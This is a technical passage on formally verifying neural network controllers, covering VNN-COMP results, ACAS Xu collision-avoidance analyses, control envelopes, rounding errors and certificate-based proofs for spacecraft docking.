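The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared these tools since 2020. Its organisers run all entries on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, when seven tools took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and again in 2026 against twelve others (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

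The competition's version of the ACAS Xu problem has 186 queries because it checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks. Katz and colleagues did the same in their later work on Marabou, the solver that followed Reluplex. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in 47. On the first 45 queries, which appear to be the property about a distant intruder, a French tool called PyRAT took at most three seconds per query, while Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours. Better hardware accounts for part of the speedup.

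SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits, so its results show how much splitting contributes. It settled 92 of the 186 queries, including only 54 of the 139 that required a proof.

The main track had 3,373 queries in total. These are the results for some of the tools:

| Tool | Queries solved | Share of all queries (%) | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
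|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 41 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 8 | 955 |

I would not treat the 94% as the chance that α,β-CROWN can settle a new query from an engineer. Entrants vote on which sets of queries go into the main track, some tools skipped whole sets, and almost a third of the queries concern two small networks that classify sentences.

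A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the main track is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties about it, though they only concern small changes to particular images. Another set of queries tests whether a controller for a simplified quadrotor drone is stable. The controller has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of those properties, although they solved all 80 queries. The time limit was under half a minute per query, so other tools might have proved some with more time. For three traffic sign networks with up to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and the other nine are unresolved.

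### Wrong answers

Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The count combines faulty counterexamples with false proofs, which are far more dangerous. Agate's author attributes the tool's poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

The scoring only partly discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores 0, so a tool gains on average by answering whenever it has a better than 94% chance of being right. That threshold may be reasonable for a competition, but it's much too low for a safety case.

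False proofs are also hard to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full marks. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2026 they stopped allowing counterexamples that slightly violated the precondition, because rounding and tolerances could have made two contradictory answers both count as correct.

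On one set of 200 queries about image classifiers, a program that always answered "holds" would have received the top score. The people who proposed the set had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, and no tool found any in the rest. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received the top score by reporting that all 200 properties hold. α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of them, though nobody has shown that any of ACT's answers is wrong.

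Another entry, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation fail to find a violation. Its author describes these answers as unsound, but the competition counts them alongside proofs.

Two sets of queries address this by including problems with known answers. One encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors occurred on this set. The other, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search methods, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on it.

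Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months. Remarkably, it came second and had no penalties. A clean record on 3,108 queries is good evidence that Vibecheck usually works, but that evidence comes from testing, and verification is meant to provide stronger assurance than testing can.

### Proofs that another program can check

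A better way to guard against errors in verification tools is to have the verifier write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For example, the proof that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1 has two cases. If x is at least 0, then y = x, which is at most 1, so a violation would mean that 1.5 ≤ 1. If x is negative, then y = −x, and the same contradiction follows.

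The checker confirms that the cases cover every x and that each one ends in a contradiction. For a larger network, the verifier can supply multipliers for each case. The checker multiplies the constraints by them, adds the results, and confirms that the sum is impossible. It never has to search, and it can use exact fractions. If a bug in the verifier produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, so users only have to trust the checker. This would also work for a verifier written by an AI.

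The main drawback of a written proof is its length. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove the distant-intruder property for 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, and a written proof would need roughly as many cases. Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Ladner and colleagues cite several later papers on producing such proofs, but still describe requiring them in VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal. In 2026 the competition accepted "holds" as an answer without a proof.

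### Correct advisories and collisions

Even a correct proof of these properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single advisory. For example, one property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly roughly straight at the intruder. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions.

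One could instead choose a property for each decision so that together they imply safety, as the invariant did for the braking rule. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, an undated set of slides by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, describes an attempt at this on a much simpler problem than ACAS Xu. In their two-dimensional game, two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed. A small network controls one aircraft by choosing its vertical acceleration, and the other aircraft, the intruder, tries to hit it.

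Genin and colleagues call a state critical if the aircraft can still escape whatever the intruder does, but only with the right acceleration now. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, there will never be a collision. They divided the state space into 23.2 million small cubes, of which about 185,000 were critical, and used a solver to check the network's choice in each critical cube.

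The solver proved only 21,400 of the critical cubes (about 12%) safe and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. Some of these failures may not be real, because the calculation used a coarse approximation of the critical region. Simulation alone could easily have made the network look better, because only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube.

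## Collision avoidance networks checked over a whole encounter

An encounter between two aircraft can last more than a minute, with a new advisory every second. To prove that the aircraft never come too close, an analysis has to combine the networks with the equations of flight and cover every sequence of advisories the networks can issue. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this proof for the 45 ACAS Xu networks over all the speeds and directions the networks were meant to handle, but it failed. They defined a collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

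### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran work backward from collisions. Suppose the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) and an intruder are flying head-on at 200 and 1,000 ft/s. They are now 400 feet apart, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second ago they were 1,600 feet apart. If the network would have advised a turn in that earlier state, the aircraft could not have reached this collision that way. If it would have advised "clear of conflict", the same check is applied to the second before that.

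There are too many states to trace one by one, so Bak and Tran add a step that rounds each state to a cell of a grid before it goes into the network. Every state in a cell then gets the same advisory, and a single run of the network settles the whole cell. The search has five steps:

1. Divide the collision states into small pieces by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first grid, with cells of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, gives 1,267,200 pieces.
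2. Take one piece and run the equations of motion backwards for one second. These equations are linear while the turn rate is constant, so the result is exact. It doesn't swell in the way the computed range of closing speeds did in the docking example.
3. List the grid cells that overlap this earlier set, and run the network on each. Five networks could have been in use, one for each possible previous advisory, so try all five.
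4. Keep the cells in which the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from the remaining cells. If none remain, no encounter can end in this piece. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

The search only runs the networks, without analyzing their ReLUs, so it works for networks of any size or type. The computation it needs depends on the number of inputs, because each input adds a dimension to the grid.

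The rounding changes the system, however. A collision of the rounded system may not happen with the original networks, so Bak and Tran replay each one without rounding. If the aircraft then miss each other, they halve the grid's cells and search again. They prove that this process ends in one of two ways: either the rounded system is safe, or the original system has a real collision. It never yields a proof that the original system is safe. To benefit from a proof, an operator would have to fly the rounded version, which behaves like a large lookup table. (The networks were a replacement for a lookup table, but the rounded version still takes up far less memory.)

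### Four collisions

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks collided too. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Length of encounter (s) | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 | Advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still collided |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 | Turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
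| 964 | 1,198 | 75 | Kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | Switched from "weak left" to "strong right" late in the encounter |

For the first case, Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that the turn starts earlier. The direction of the turn also seems to be at fault. With the positions and speeds they give, a steady weak left turn starting at the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart.

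The second case is more worrying, because the system caused the collision. If the ownship had flown straight, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away. Developers often evaluate collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions.

The third case only just counts as a collision, since the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart at the end. Bak and Tran think a jump in one of the network's inputs probably led to the fourth collision. The network receives the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crossed the line directly behind the ownship, this angle jumped from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft had barely moved relative to each other. The advisory switched at that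 moment.

They also checked whether simulation would have found these cases. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the aircraft at converging altitudes. Each same-altitude batch contained about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. The converging-altitude batches averaged 0.07 collisions, so a tester who ran only one batch would have had about a 93% chance of seeing none. The same-altitude collisions also came from a narrow range of speeds. The slowest intruder in any of them flew at 928 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s.

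### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Using a finer grid, the search covered 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no route to a collision. The rounded system is therefore safe in this speed range, under the assumptions of the analysis. It is unsafe between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the range that includes the third case in the table.

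The analysis assumes perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory exactly and immediately, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The collisions are more convincing because the networks failed in easier conditions than they would meet in service. An intruder near the speed of sound and an ownship at about 80 miles per hour are an unusual combination, but the networks' operating range includes it. The assumptions also make the proof less useful, since it does not cover an intruder that turns.

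The proof also does not rule out a collision between checks. Bak and Tran check once a second, and two aircraft each flying at 1,200 ft/s can close by 2,400 feet in that time. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could enter and leave it between checks. They say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, though this would slightly enlarge the sets of states.

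*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gave an earlier closed-loop proof for smaller networks in a similar horizontal system. Its method works forwards and can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots. According to Bak and Tran, it took 227 processor-hours for a single pair of speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s. For the same speeds, the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, using at most about two processor-hours, but it did not allow for any of those errors or delays.

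### Checking only the states that matter

Most of the work in such a proof concerns states in which the advisory makes no difference to safety. If the intruder is far above and climbing, for example, any command is safe. The critical-state method, which Genin and colleagues developed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), leaves these states out. It grew out of a different design, described in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021). In that design, a proved fallback controller took over from the main one whenever a particular action was needed to avoid a collision. The team worried that the two controllers might interfere with each other and stop the vehicle from making progress towards its goal, so they looked for a way to verify the network itself.

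Besides the critical states, in which only the right action now leaves an escape, Genin and colleagues define "safeable" states, in which the aircraft can still escape after any action. In the remaining states, no action guarantees an escape, or a collision is already certain. The docking craft has the same three kinds of state if it can only coast or brake. When d − v is at least 6v², it may coast or brake. When d is at least 6v² but d − v is not, it must brake. When d is less than 6v², neither action leaves an escape.

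If an encounter starts in a safeable state, the next state is safeable or critical whatever the network does. If the network also chooses correctly in every critical state, every later state is safeable or critical until the aircraft have passed each other. The proof therefore only needs to cover the network's choices in critical states, which made up 0.8% of the cubes in APL's game.

A choice is correct if the aircraft accelerates enough to pass safely on one side of the intruder. The required acceleration is a nonlinear function of the state, which would slow the solver down. Genin and colleagues replaced the function with a cautious constant for each cube, which causes some false alarms. The constants were easy to calculate because the function only rises or only falls along each axis.

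The network that passed in only about 12% of the critical cubes had just two hidden layers of 16 units, and had learned to minimise altitude changes as well as avoid the intruder. The intruder was also much harder to avoid than Bak and Tran's, because it steered towards the aircraft throughout the encounter.

### Proving an envelope first

Like the critical-state method, the method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) needs a description of the safe choices in every state. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands for each state without choosing between them. For the docking craft, an envelope could permit full braking at any time and coasting whenever d − v is at least 6v². The braking rule is one controller inside this envelope, and a network that sometimes brakes earlier to reduce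 wear on the thruster could be another.

The first step is to prove that every controller inside the envelope is safe. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs, and can describe both a controller's choices and continuous motion. The claim has this form:

start → [(control ; motion)*] safe

The star means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of rounds, whichever permitted commands the controller issues. The proof uses an invariant, as the proof of the braking rule did, so its length doesn't depend on the length of the journey. It also covers the motion between decisions, which Bak and Tran's once-a-second checks miss. The program KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof.

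Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with one car following another. Their invariant requires the distance between the cars to be at least v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B is the strongest braking. With the docking craft's braking of 1/12 m/s², this minimum equals 6v².

The second step is to check the network. A tool uses the proved model to derive a formula specifying which commands the envelope permits in each state. A solver then looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's command violates the formula. If there is no such state, the network always stays inside the envelope. The envelope's proof of safety for unlimited time then applies to the network too, even though the solver examines only one decision at a time.

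Most of these solvers accept only linear conditions, but the formula contains a v² term. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight segments and divide the problem into linear queries, which they pass to an existing solver. The approximation can produce false alarms near the curves. But in the region around each alarm, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is linear and a general-purpose solver can quickly check the exact curved condition. This last check makes the method complete as well as sound.

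### Two safe networks and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a vertical version of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They analysed eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". Each has six hidden layers of 45 units. They took the envelope from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues and assumed that the intruder flies level.

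The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed after checks of about 21 and 17 minutes. The other six failed. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes per network, and listing all the unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then issued an advisory to descend, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later.

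The two safe results leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the intruder could climb or descend. The system also switches networks whenever the advisory changes. A change from "do not climb" to "descend" puts the aircraft under one of the unsafe networks, so the system as a whole has no guarantee for unlimited time.

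Complete lists of unsafe regions can help repair a network. One car-following network chose unsafe accelerations for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the training runs in the listed regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except when the cars were almost touching, where an emergency brake could take over.

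In another example, a network steered a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind for 30,000 steps without a crash. The solver then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The test runs had not revealed the danger because crashes required particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the random wind used for training and testing.

### When the arithmetic rounds

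These proofs treat the network's output as an exact real number. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows how that can go wrong with a robot that drives towards a wall. Once per cycle, the robot chooses a non-negative speed, and the envelope permits any speed that doesn't take it past the wall before the next choice.

In real arithmetic this is safe. But suppose the robot has stopped 1 cm from the wall and rounding turns its commanded speed of zero into 0.001 m/s. After ten seconds it touches the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, since the robot can't reverse and each error takes it a little closer. No controller inside this envelope is safe with rounding, however small the error.

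A robot that can reverse doesn't have this problem because it can choose a speed low enough to allow for the largest error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert generalize this into a test framed as a game. The controller picks a permitted command, and an opponent then changes it by any amount up to a fixed bound. The envelope is robust if the controller always has a command that is safe against every such change. The opponent can also distort the measurements, which covers sensor errors.

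The envelope for the car-following network failed this test because it allowed the car to get so close that only braking at full strength would prevent a crash, and a real brake may deliver slightly less. The docking rule failed with a 0.9-newton thruster for the same reason. The researchers changed the envelope and proved the new version safe and robust.

They then checked that the network stays inside the envelope even after the worst permitted change to its output. The tool Daisy generated code in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers. Daisy calculates an upper limit on the total rounding error and gives each number enough bits to keep that limit within the permitted change, so the proof also covers the generated code.

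When a network picks from a list of advisories by score, a tiny rounding error can change its choice if two scores are almost equal. Computing with more bits makes such states rarer but can't eliminate them. The proof therefore has to show that both advisories are safe wherever an error could switch them.

The two safe vertical networks passed this stricter check. It took 27 minutes for "do not climb" and 19 for "do not descend", compared with 19 and 16 minutes on the same computer when numerical errors were ignored. Daisy needed 42 bits per number when it used the same precision throughout, and took about 1.8 hours per network to generate mixed-precision code. These results assume an intruder in level flight. They also apply only to the code that Daisy produced, so an ordinary floating-point version of either network would need its own error analysis.

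Bak and Tran's method largely avoids this problem because it runs the networks in the computer's own arithmetic. For each grid cell, the flight computer would have to give the same advisory as the computer used for the analysis, which engineers could check by running every cell on the flight computer.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Backward search | Critical states | Control envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
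| Networks | 45 ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs | One small network for a simplified game | Eight networks for vertical advisories |
| Time horizon | Whole encounter, checked once a second | Whole encounter, if every critical state passes | Unlimited, if every decision stays inside the envelope |
| Intruder | Flies straight at constant speed | Steers towards the aircraft | Flies level |
| Sensor and rounding errors | No sensor errors; runs the network's actual arithmetic | None | None in 2024; a bounded error in 2025 |
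| Result | Collisions; safe at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 12% of critical cubes passed | Two networks safe, six unsafe |
| Computing time | Under a minute for a typical collision, 32 minutes for the proof | Not published | About 20 minutes for a proof, up to 5.5 hours to list all violations |

Proving safety for unlimited time matters more for cars than for aircraft. A car may follow another for hours, whereas an encounter in the air is over in a few minutes, and the backward search already covers encounters of any length. Teuber and colleagues tried four tools that track the closed loop forward in time on their car-following network. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the states were safe for a tenth of a second. After they retrained the network, their own method covered all the states for unlimited time in about two minutes.

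Teuber and colleagues also applied APL's approximation by boxes to the same car-following problem. On an unsafe network, it gave no answer in 50 hours, while their own method took 87 seconds. This comparison is less reliable because APL had not published its networks or exact formulas, so they had to build their own version. I still expect an exact treatment of the curves to do better than boxes as the number of inputs grows, since the number of boxes multiplies with each input.

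The computing times do not include human work, which is greatest for the envelope method. That method needs a proved envelope before it can start, while the backward search needs only equations of motion that can run in reverse. Researchers already have envelopes for a range of vehicles, and computers can now derive some of them. *CESAR* (2023) describes a method for doing this. For example, for a train that must stop before the end of its track, the method finds the formula for when the train may accelerate, and braking is always permitted.

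## A spacecraft docking controller proved with a certificate

Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network alongside the docking controller rather than starting from a proved envelope. This second network, the certificate, assigns a number to every state. The team used a solver to prove that these numbers change in a way that guarantees both safety and docking.

### The docking task

The craft moves in the plane of its orbit, with the target spacecraft at the origin. Its position (x, y) and velocity (ẋ, ẏ) obey the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, the standard description of motion near a target on a circular orbit:

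ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + F_x/m
ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

One dot stands for a rate of change and two dots for an acceleration. The mass m is 12 kg, and the thrusts F_x and F_y each range from −1 to 1 newton. The constant n is 0.001027 radians per second, so an orbit takes about 102 minutes. The terms with n bend the path of a drifting craft, but they are weak at short range. For a craft 10 metres away moving at 0.2 m/s, they add at most about 0.0004 m/s², while a thruster can add up to 0.083 m/s².

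The safety property is a speed limit of 0.2 + 2nr metres per second at a distance of r metres, or about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres. The liveness property is that the craft eventually docks, meaning it comes within half a metre of the target. For the proof, Mandal and colleagues shrank this circular docking region to a square 0.7 metres wide that fits inside it, because the solver needs straight edges. They also replaced the square roots in the speed limit with polygonal approximations, chosen so that every state above the true limit still counts as unsafe.

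These equations are manageable with a conventional controller. Chan and Mitra (2017), in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, applied them to a 500 kg craft that starts about a kilometre from its target. Their controller multiplies position and velocity by fixed constants, with one set of constants beyond 100 metres and another inside. While one set is in use, the whole closed loop is linear, so every path is a combination of a few others. Five simulations are then enough to calculate where the craft will go from any point in a starting region. They used three reachability tools to verify most of their models over four hours of flight, with a speed limit of 5 cm/s inside 100 metres.

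A ReLU network lacks this advantage because it applies a different linear formula in each of many small regions, and the spacecraft crosses between them as it flies.

### Attempts without a certificate

Larger networks were not reliably safer in the 4,000-run tests, so testing gave little guidance on which network to trust. Chaining copies of the network was also unpromising because the chain would contain many ReLUs.

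*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, a companion study by largely the same team, describes several other attempts. The most successful used k-induction, which covers k steps ahead from an arbitrary state instead of the single step covered by ordinary induction. This helps when progress is uneven.

A spacecraft that is drifting away from its target keeps receding for a while even under a good controller, so distance alone is not a reliable measure of progress. The team therefore set out to prove that after some number of steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by a fixed amount. They measured distance as |x| + |y|, and speed in the same way, to avoid square roots. The speed can't keep falling forever, so the craft must at some point start getting closer.

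The original network, with 256 units per layer, failed this test for every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away from the target for many steps before turning around. To make the network easier to verify, the team cut each layer to 20 units, started training runs 5 metres from the target instead of 150, and rewarded the network for reducing |x| + |y|. They also removed the craft's speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs.

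Marabou proved the property for the new network, for all positions within 25 metres and speeds within 0.2 m/s along each axis. The team divided these states into 71 regions, and the number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 12. Computing time for all the regions totalled about 3.8 hours, and the regions near the dock took the longest.

The study's abstract presents this property as a way of verifying liveness, but proving it does not establish that the craft docks. A craft could move a centimetre closer, drift back, and repeat this forever without violating the property. To rule that out, the team would also have to prove that a craft moving towards the target goes on to get closer by some minimum amount, which they left to future work. The property doesn't cover the speed limit either.

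The team also tried dividing the state space into a grid of cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If no path of arrows forms a loop or leaves the grid, every craft must end up at the dock. But one suitable state is enough for an arrow, and the next arrow may depend on a different state in the same cell, so the graph contained loops and exits that a real craft wouldn't follow. Using smaller cells didn't remove them. They came mostly from states with almost no velocity, where a tiny difference decides which way the craft moves.

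### Three conditions

A certificate lets engineers prove a property of a whole flight by checking single steps. The idea goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed in 1892 that a system settles down if an energy-like function of its state keeps falling. Engineers use these Lyapunov functions to prove liveness and barrier functions to prove safety. A barrier function has a high value in every unsafe state, and its value never reaches that level as the system runs.

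Mandal and colleagues combine the two in one function V. They call it a reach-while-avoid certificate, and it has to meet three conditions, where α is greater than β and ε is greater than zero:

1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. If V is at most β and the craft has not docked, V is lower by at least ε at the next step.
3. V is at least α in every unsafe state.

For example, suppose a craft starts at most 11 metres away and approaches in a straight line at a steady 0.1 m/s, and every state beyond 12 metres is unsafe. If d is the craft's current distance in metres, then V = d/11 is a certificate, because it is at most 1 at the start, falls by about 0.009 every second, and is at least 1.09 in every unsafe state.

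These conditions guarantee that the craft docks without entering an unsafe state. V starts at or below β and falls by at least ε at every step until docking, so it never exceeds β. In an unsafe state V would be at least α, which is greater than β, so the craft never enters one. V also has a lowest value, ψ, so the craft must dock within (β − ψ)/ε steps. In the example, ψ is 0 and the limit is 110 seconds.

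For the real craft, V has to depend on velocity as well as distance, and there is no general method for finding such a function. Traditional methods need an expert to design it or work only for special classes of equations, such as polynomials. Mandal and colleagues therefore trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs to serve as V. Some other researchers train certificates in a similar way but check them only on sample data, which provides no guarantee. Evolutionary search can look for a formula instead of training a network.

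To check condition 2, the solver needs one copy of the controller and two copies of the certificate, one for the current state and one for the next. That makes 160 ReLUs, plus those that encode the thrust and speed limits. The number stays the same however long the flight lasts.

### Training until no counterexample is left

Mandal and colleagues start with a controller that has learned to dock in simulation, then train it together with the certificate on a set of sample states. The training penalises any starting state in which V is above 1, and gives ten times as much weight to states in which V fails to fall. The target is for V to fall by 0.0001 per step, a thousand times what the proof requires, so the networks can still pass if V falls by slightly less between the samples.

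Once the penalty reaches zero, Marabou searches all the states for a violation. If it finds one, the program adds several nearby states to the training data and resumes training. The extra states make the networks less likely to become correct at a single point while remaining wrong at its neighbours. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no violations remain. In the successful experiments, this took between two and six rounds on average.

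The networks can also satisfy condition 2 trivially by making V greater than β almost everywhere, because the condition applies only where V is at most β. Condition 1 prevents this by requiring low values of V in the starting states, but the training data must include enough of those states for the penalty to have an effect.

Mandal and colleagues tried the basic loop on five square starting regions, from ±1 to ±5 metres along each axis, with five attempts at each and a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Only one of the 25 attempts produced a proof, which was for the smallest square and took three hours.

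Filtering improved the results considerably. Simple formulas describe the docked and unsafe states, so the certificate network doesn't need to learn them. A wrapper checks the formulas first, returning −10 for a docked state and 1.2 for an unsafe one, and runs the network only for the remaining states. Condition 3 then holds automatically, and Marabou has less to check. With filtering, all attempts succeeded for ±1 and ±2 metres, two of five for ±3 metres, and none for ±4 or ±5 metres.

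### Five certificates in sequence

Mandal and colleagues covered larger squares by dividing the approach into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. In the sequence that reached ±11 metres, the first stage covers starts within ±3 metres of the target. The second covers ±5 metres, but its controller only has to bring the craft to a state where the first certificate is at most 1. From there, the first controller is guaranteed to dock. Three more stages extend the square to ±7, ±9 and ±11 metres in the same way.

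The craft is usually still moving when one controller hands over to the next. Condition 2 covers this case because it applies to every state in which V is at most 1, including those in which the craft is moving.

The table shows how many of five attempts produced a proof. For sequences, it counts attempts at the last stage:

| Starting square | One certificate | One certificate with filtering | Sequence of filtered certificates |
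|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 | 5 | Not tried |
| ±2 m | 0 | 5 | Not tried |
| ±3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 (two stages) |
| ±4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (two or three stages) |
| ±5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (two to four stages) |
| ±11 m | Not tried | Not tried | 5 (five stages) |

The five stages for ±11 metres took about 5.7 hours in total, counting only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage. If the final stage takes its average time instead, the total rises to 7.7 hours. Mandal and colleagues have no general method for choosing the intermediate squares, and the choice affects the time. For ±6 metres, one sequence of squares took 2.7 hours at best and another 5.2 hours.

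The spacecraft would have to carry the certificates as well as the controllers, because it needs the next stage's certificate to determine when to switch. Five controllers and four certificates contain about 7,250 numbers in total, which is still a tiny amount of data. But an error in evaluating a certificate on board could make the spacecraft switch at the wrong moment.

### What the docking proof covers

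The proof applies to small controllers that Mandal and colleagues retrained until they passed, and to the rule that switches between them. It does not cover the seven networks from the 4,000-run tests. So the method can produce a safe controller, but it isn't designed to determine whether an existing one is safe. If the loop times out, the cause could be a bad controller, too small a certificate network, or too little time.

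The stated guarantee covers only starting states with zero velocity, so it does not include a craft that is drifting when it reaches the edge of the square. The proof may still cover such a craft. An operator could evaluate the certificate at the craft's actual position and velocity, and if the result is at most 1, the proof applies from that state on. The proof cannot cover a craft drifting at 0.3 m/s, because it is already above the speed limit.

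The guarantee of docking is also weak, because Condition 2 requires V to fall by only one ten-millionth per step. If V ranged from 1 down to 0, the proof would allow ten million steps before docking, or almost four months at one step per second. In simulation, most of the tested networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. Guaranteeing docking within ten minutes would require a much larger ε or a separate proof.

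Such a small ε leaves almost no room for error. If a thruster delivers slightly less force than the network commands, or a position reading is slightly off, V may not fall as the proof requires. In the model, measurements are perfect and there are no delays or faults. The model also leaves out the craft's attitude, so the thrusters push along the two axes whichever way the craft is facing. Mandal and colleagues could try the remedy that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used for control envelopes, and require V to fall even after the worst error within a fixed bound. This stricter requirement would make the networks harder to train.

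Marabou checked the conditions only at the moments when the controller makes a decision. Leaving the time between decisions unchecked matters much less for docking than it did for the collision avoidance networks. While the thrust is constant, the velocity changes at an almost constant rate, so the speed is highest at the beginning or end of a step. The speed limit changes slightly with distance, but with one-second steps, the craft could exceed it between checks by only about a quarter of a millimetre per second.

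Thruster failure is a more important omission. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft used up its propellant during a rendezvous and collided with the satellite it was approaching. Chan and Mitra checked for this kind of accident by letting the thrusters shut down at any moment in a window of up to five minutes and verifying that the drifting craft would still miss its target. The docking proof does not rule out a collision after the thrusters fail, although the craft would be moving at no more than about 0.2 m/s.

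### Certifying whole patches of trajectories

The European Space Agency (ESA) has worked on a method for verifying a trained controller without changing it. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes how to track a whole region of starting states forward in time at once, using polynomials instead of ranges.

In the docking craft example, the closing speed starts between 0.10 and 0.14 m/s, and the controller halves it each second. The starting speed can be written as 0.12 + 0.02s, where s is between −1 and 1. The speed is 0.06 + 0.01s after one second and 0.03 + 0.005s after two, which gives the exact final range of 0.025 to 0.035 m/s. The calculation with separate ranges gave −0.015 to 0.075 m/s. The polynomial gives a narrower range because it expresses both the speed and the reduction in terms of the same s.

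For a real controller, the exact formula is too complicated, so ESA's method uses a Taylor polynomial, an approximation that is accurate near the centre of the patch. When the approximation becomes too inaccurate, the method splits the patch into smaller ones. It can also calculate a polynomial for a particular event, such as the closest approach to another spacecraft. It then adds an upper estimate of the approximation error and works out the range of possible results. If the whole range is acceptable, so is every trajectory that starts in the patch.

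This method suits mission analysis, where engineers usually rely on random simulations. It also produces a map of where the controller works, so a failed patch does not invalidate the others. But the method has to follow each patch for the whole flight, and the number of patches could grow quickly with more state variables. ESA's project description does not give patch sizes or computing times.

### Checking a certificate in flight

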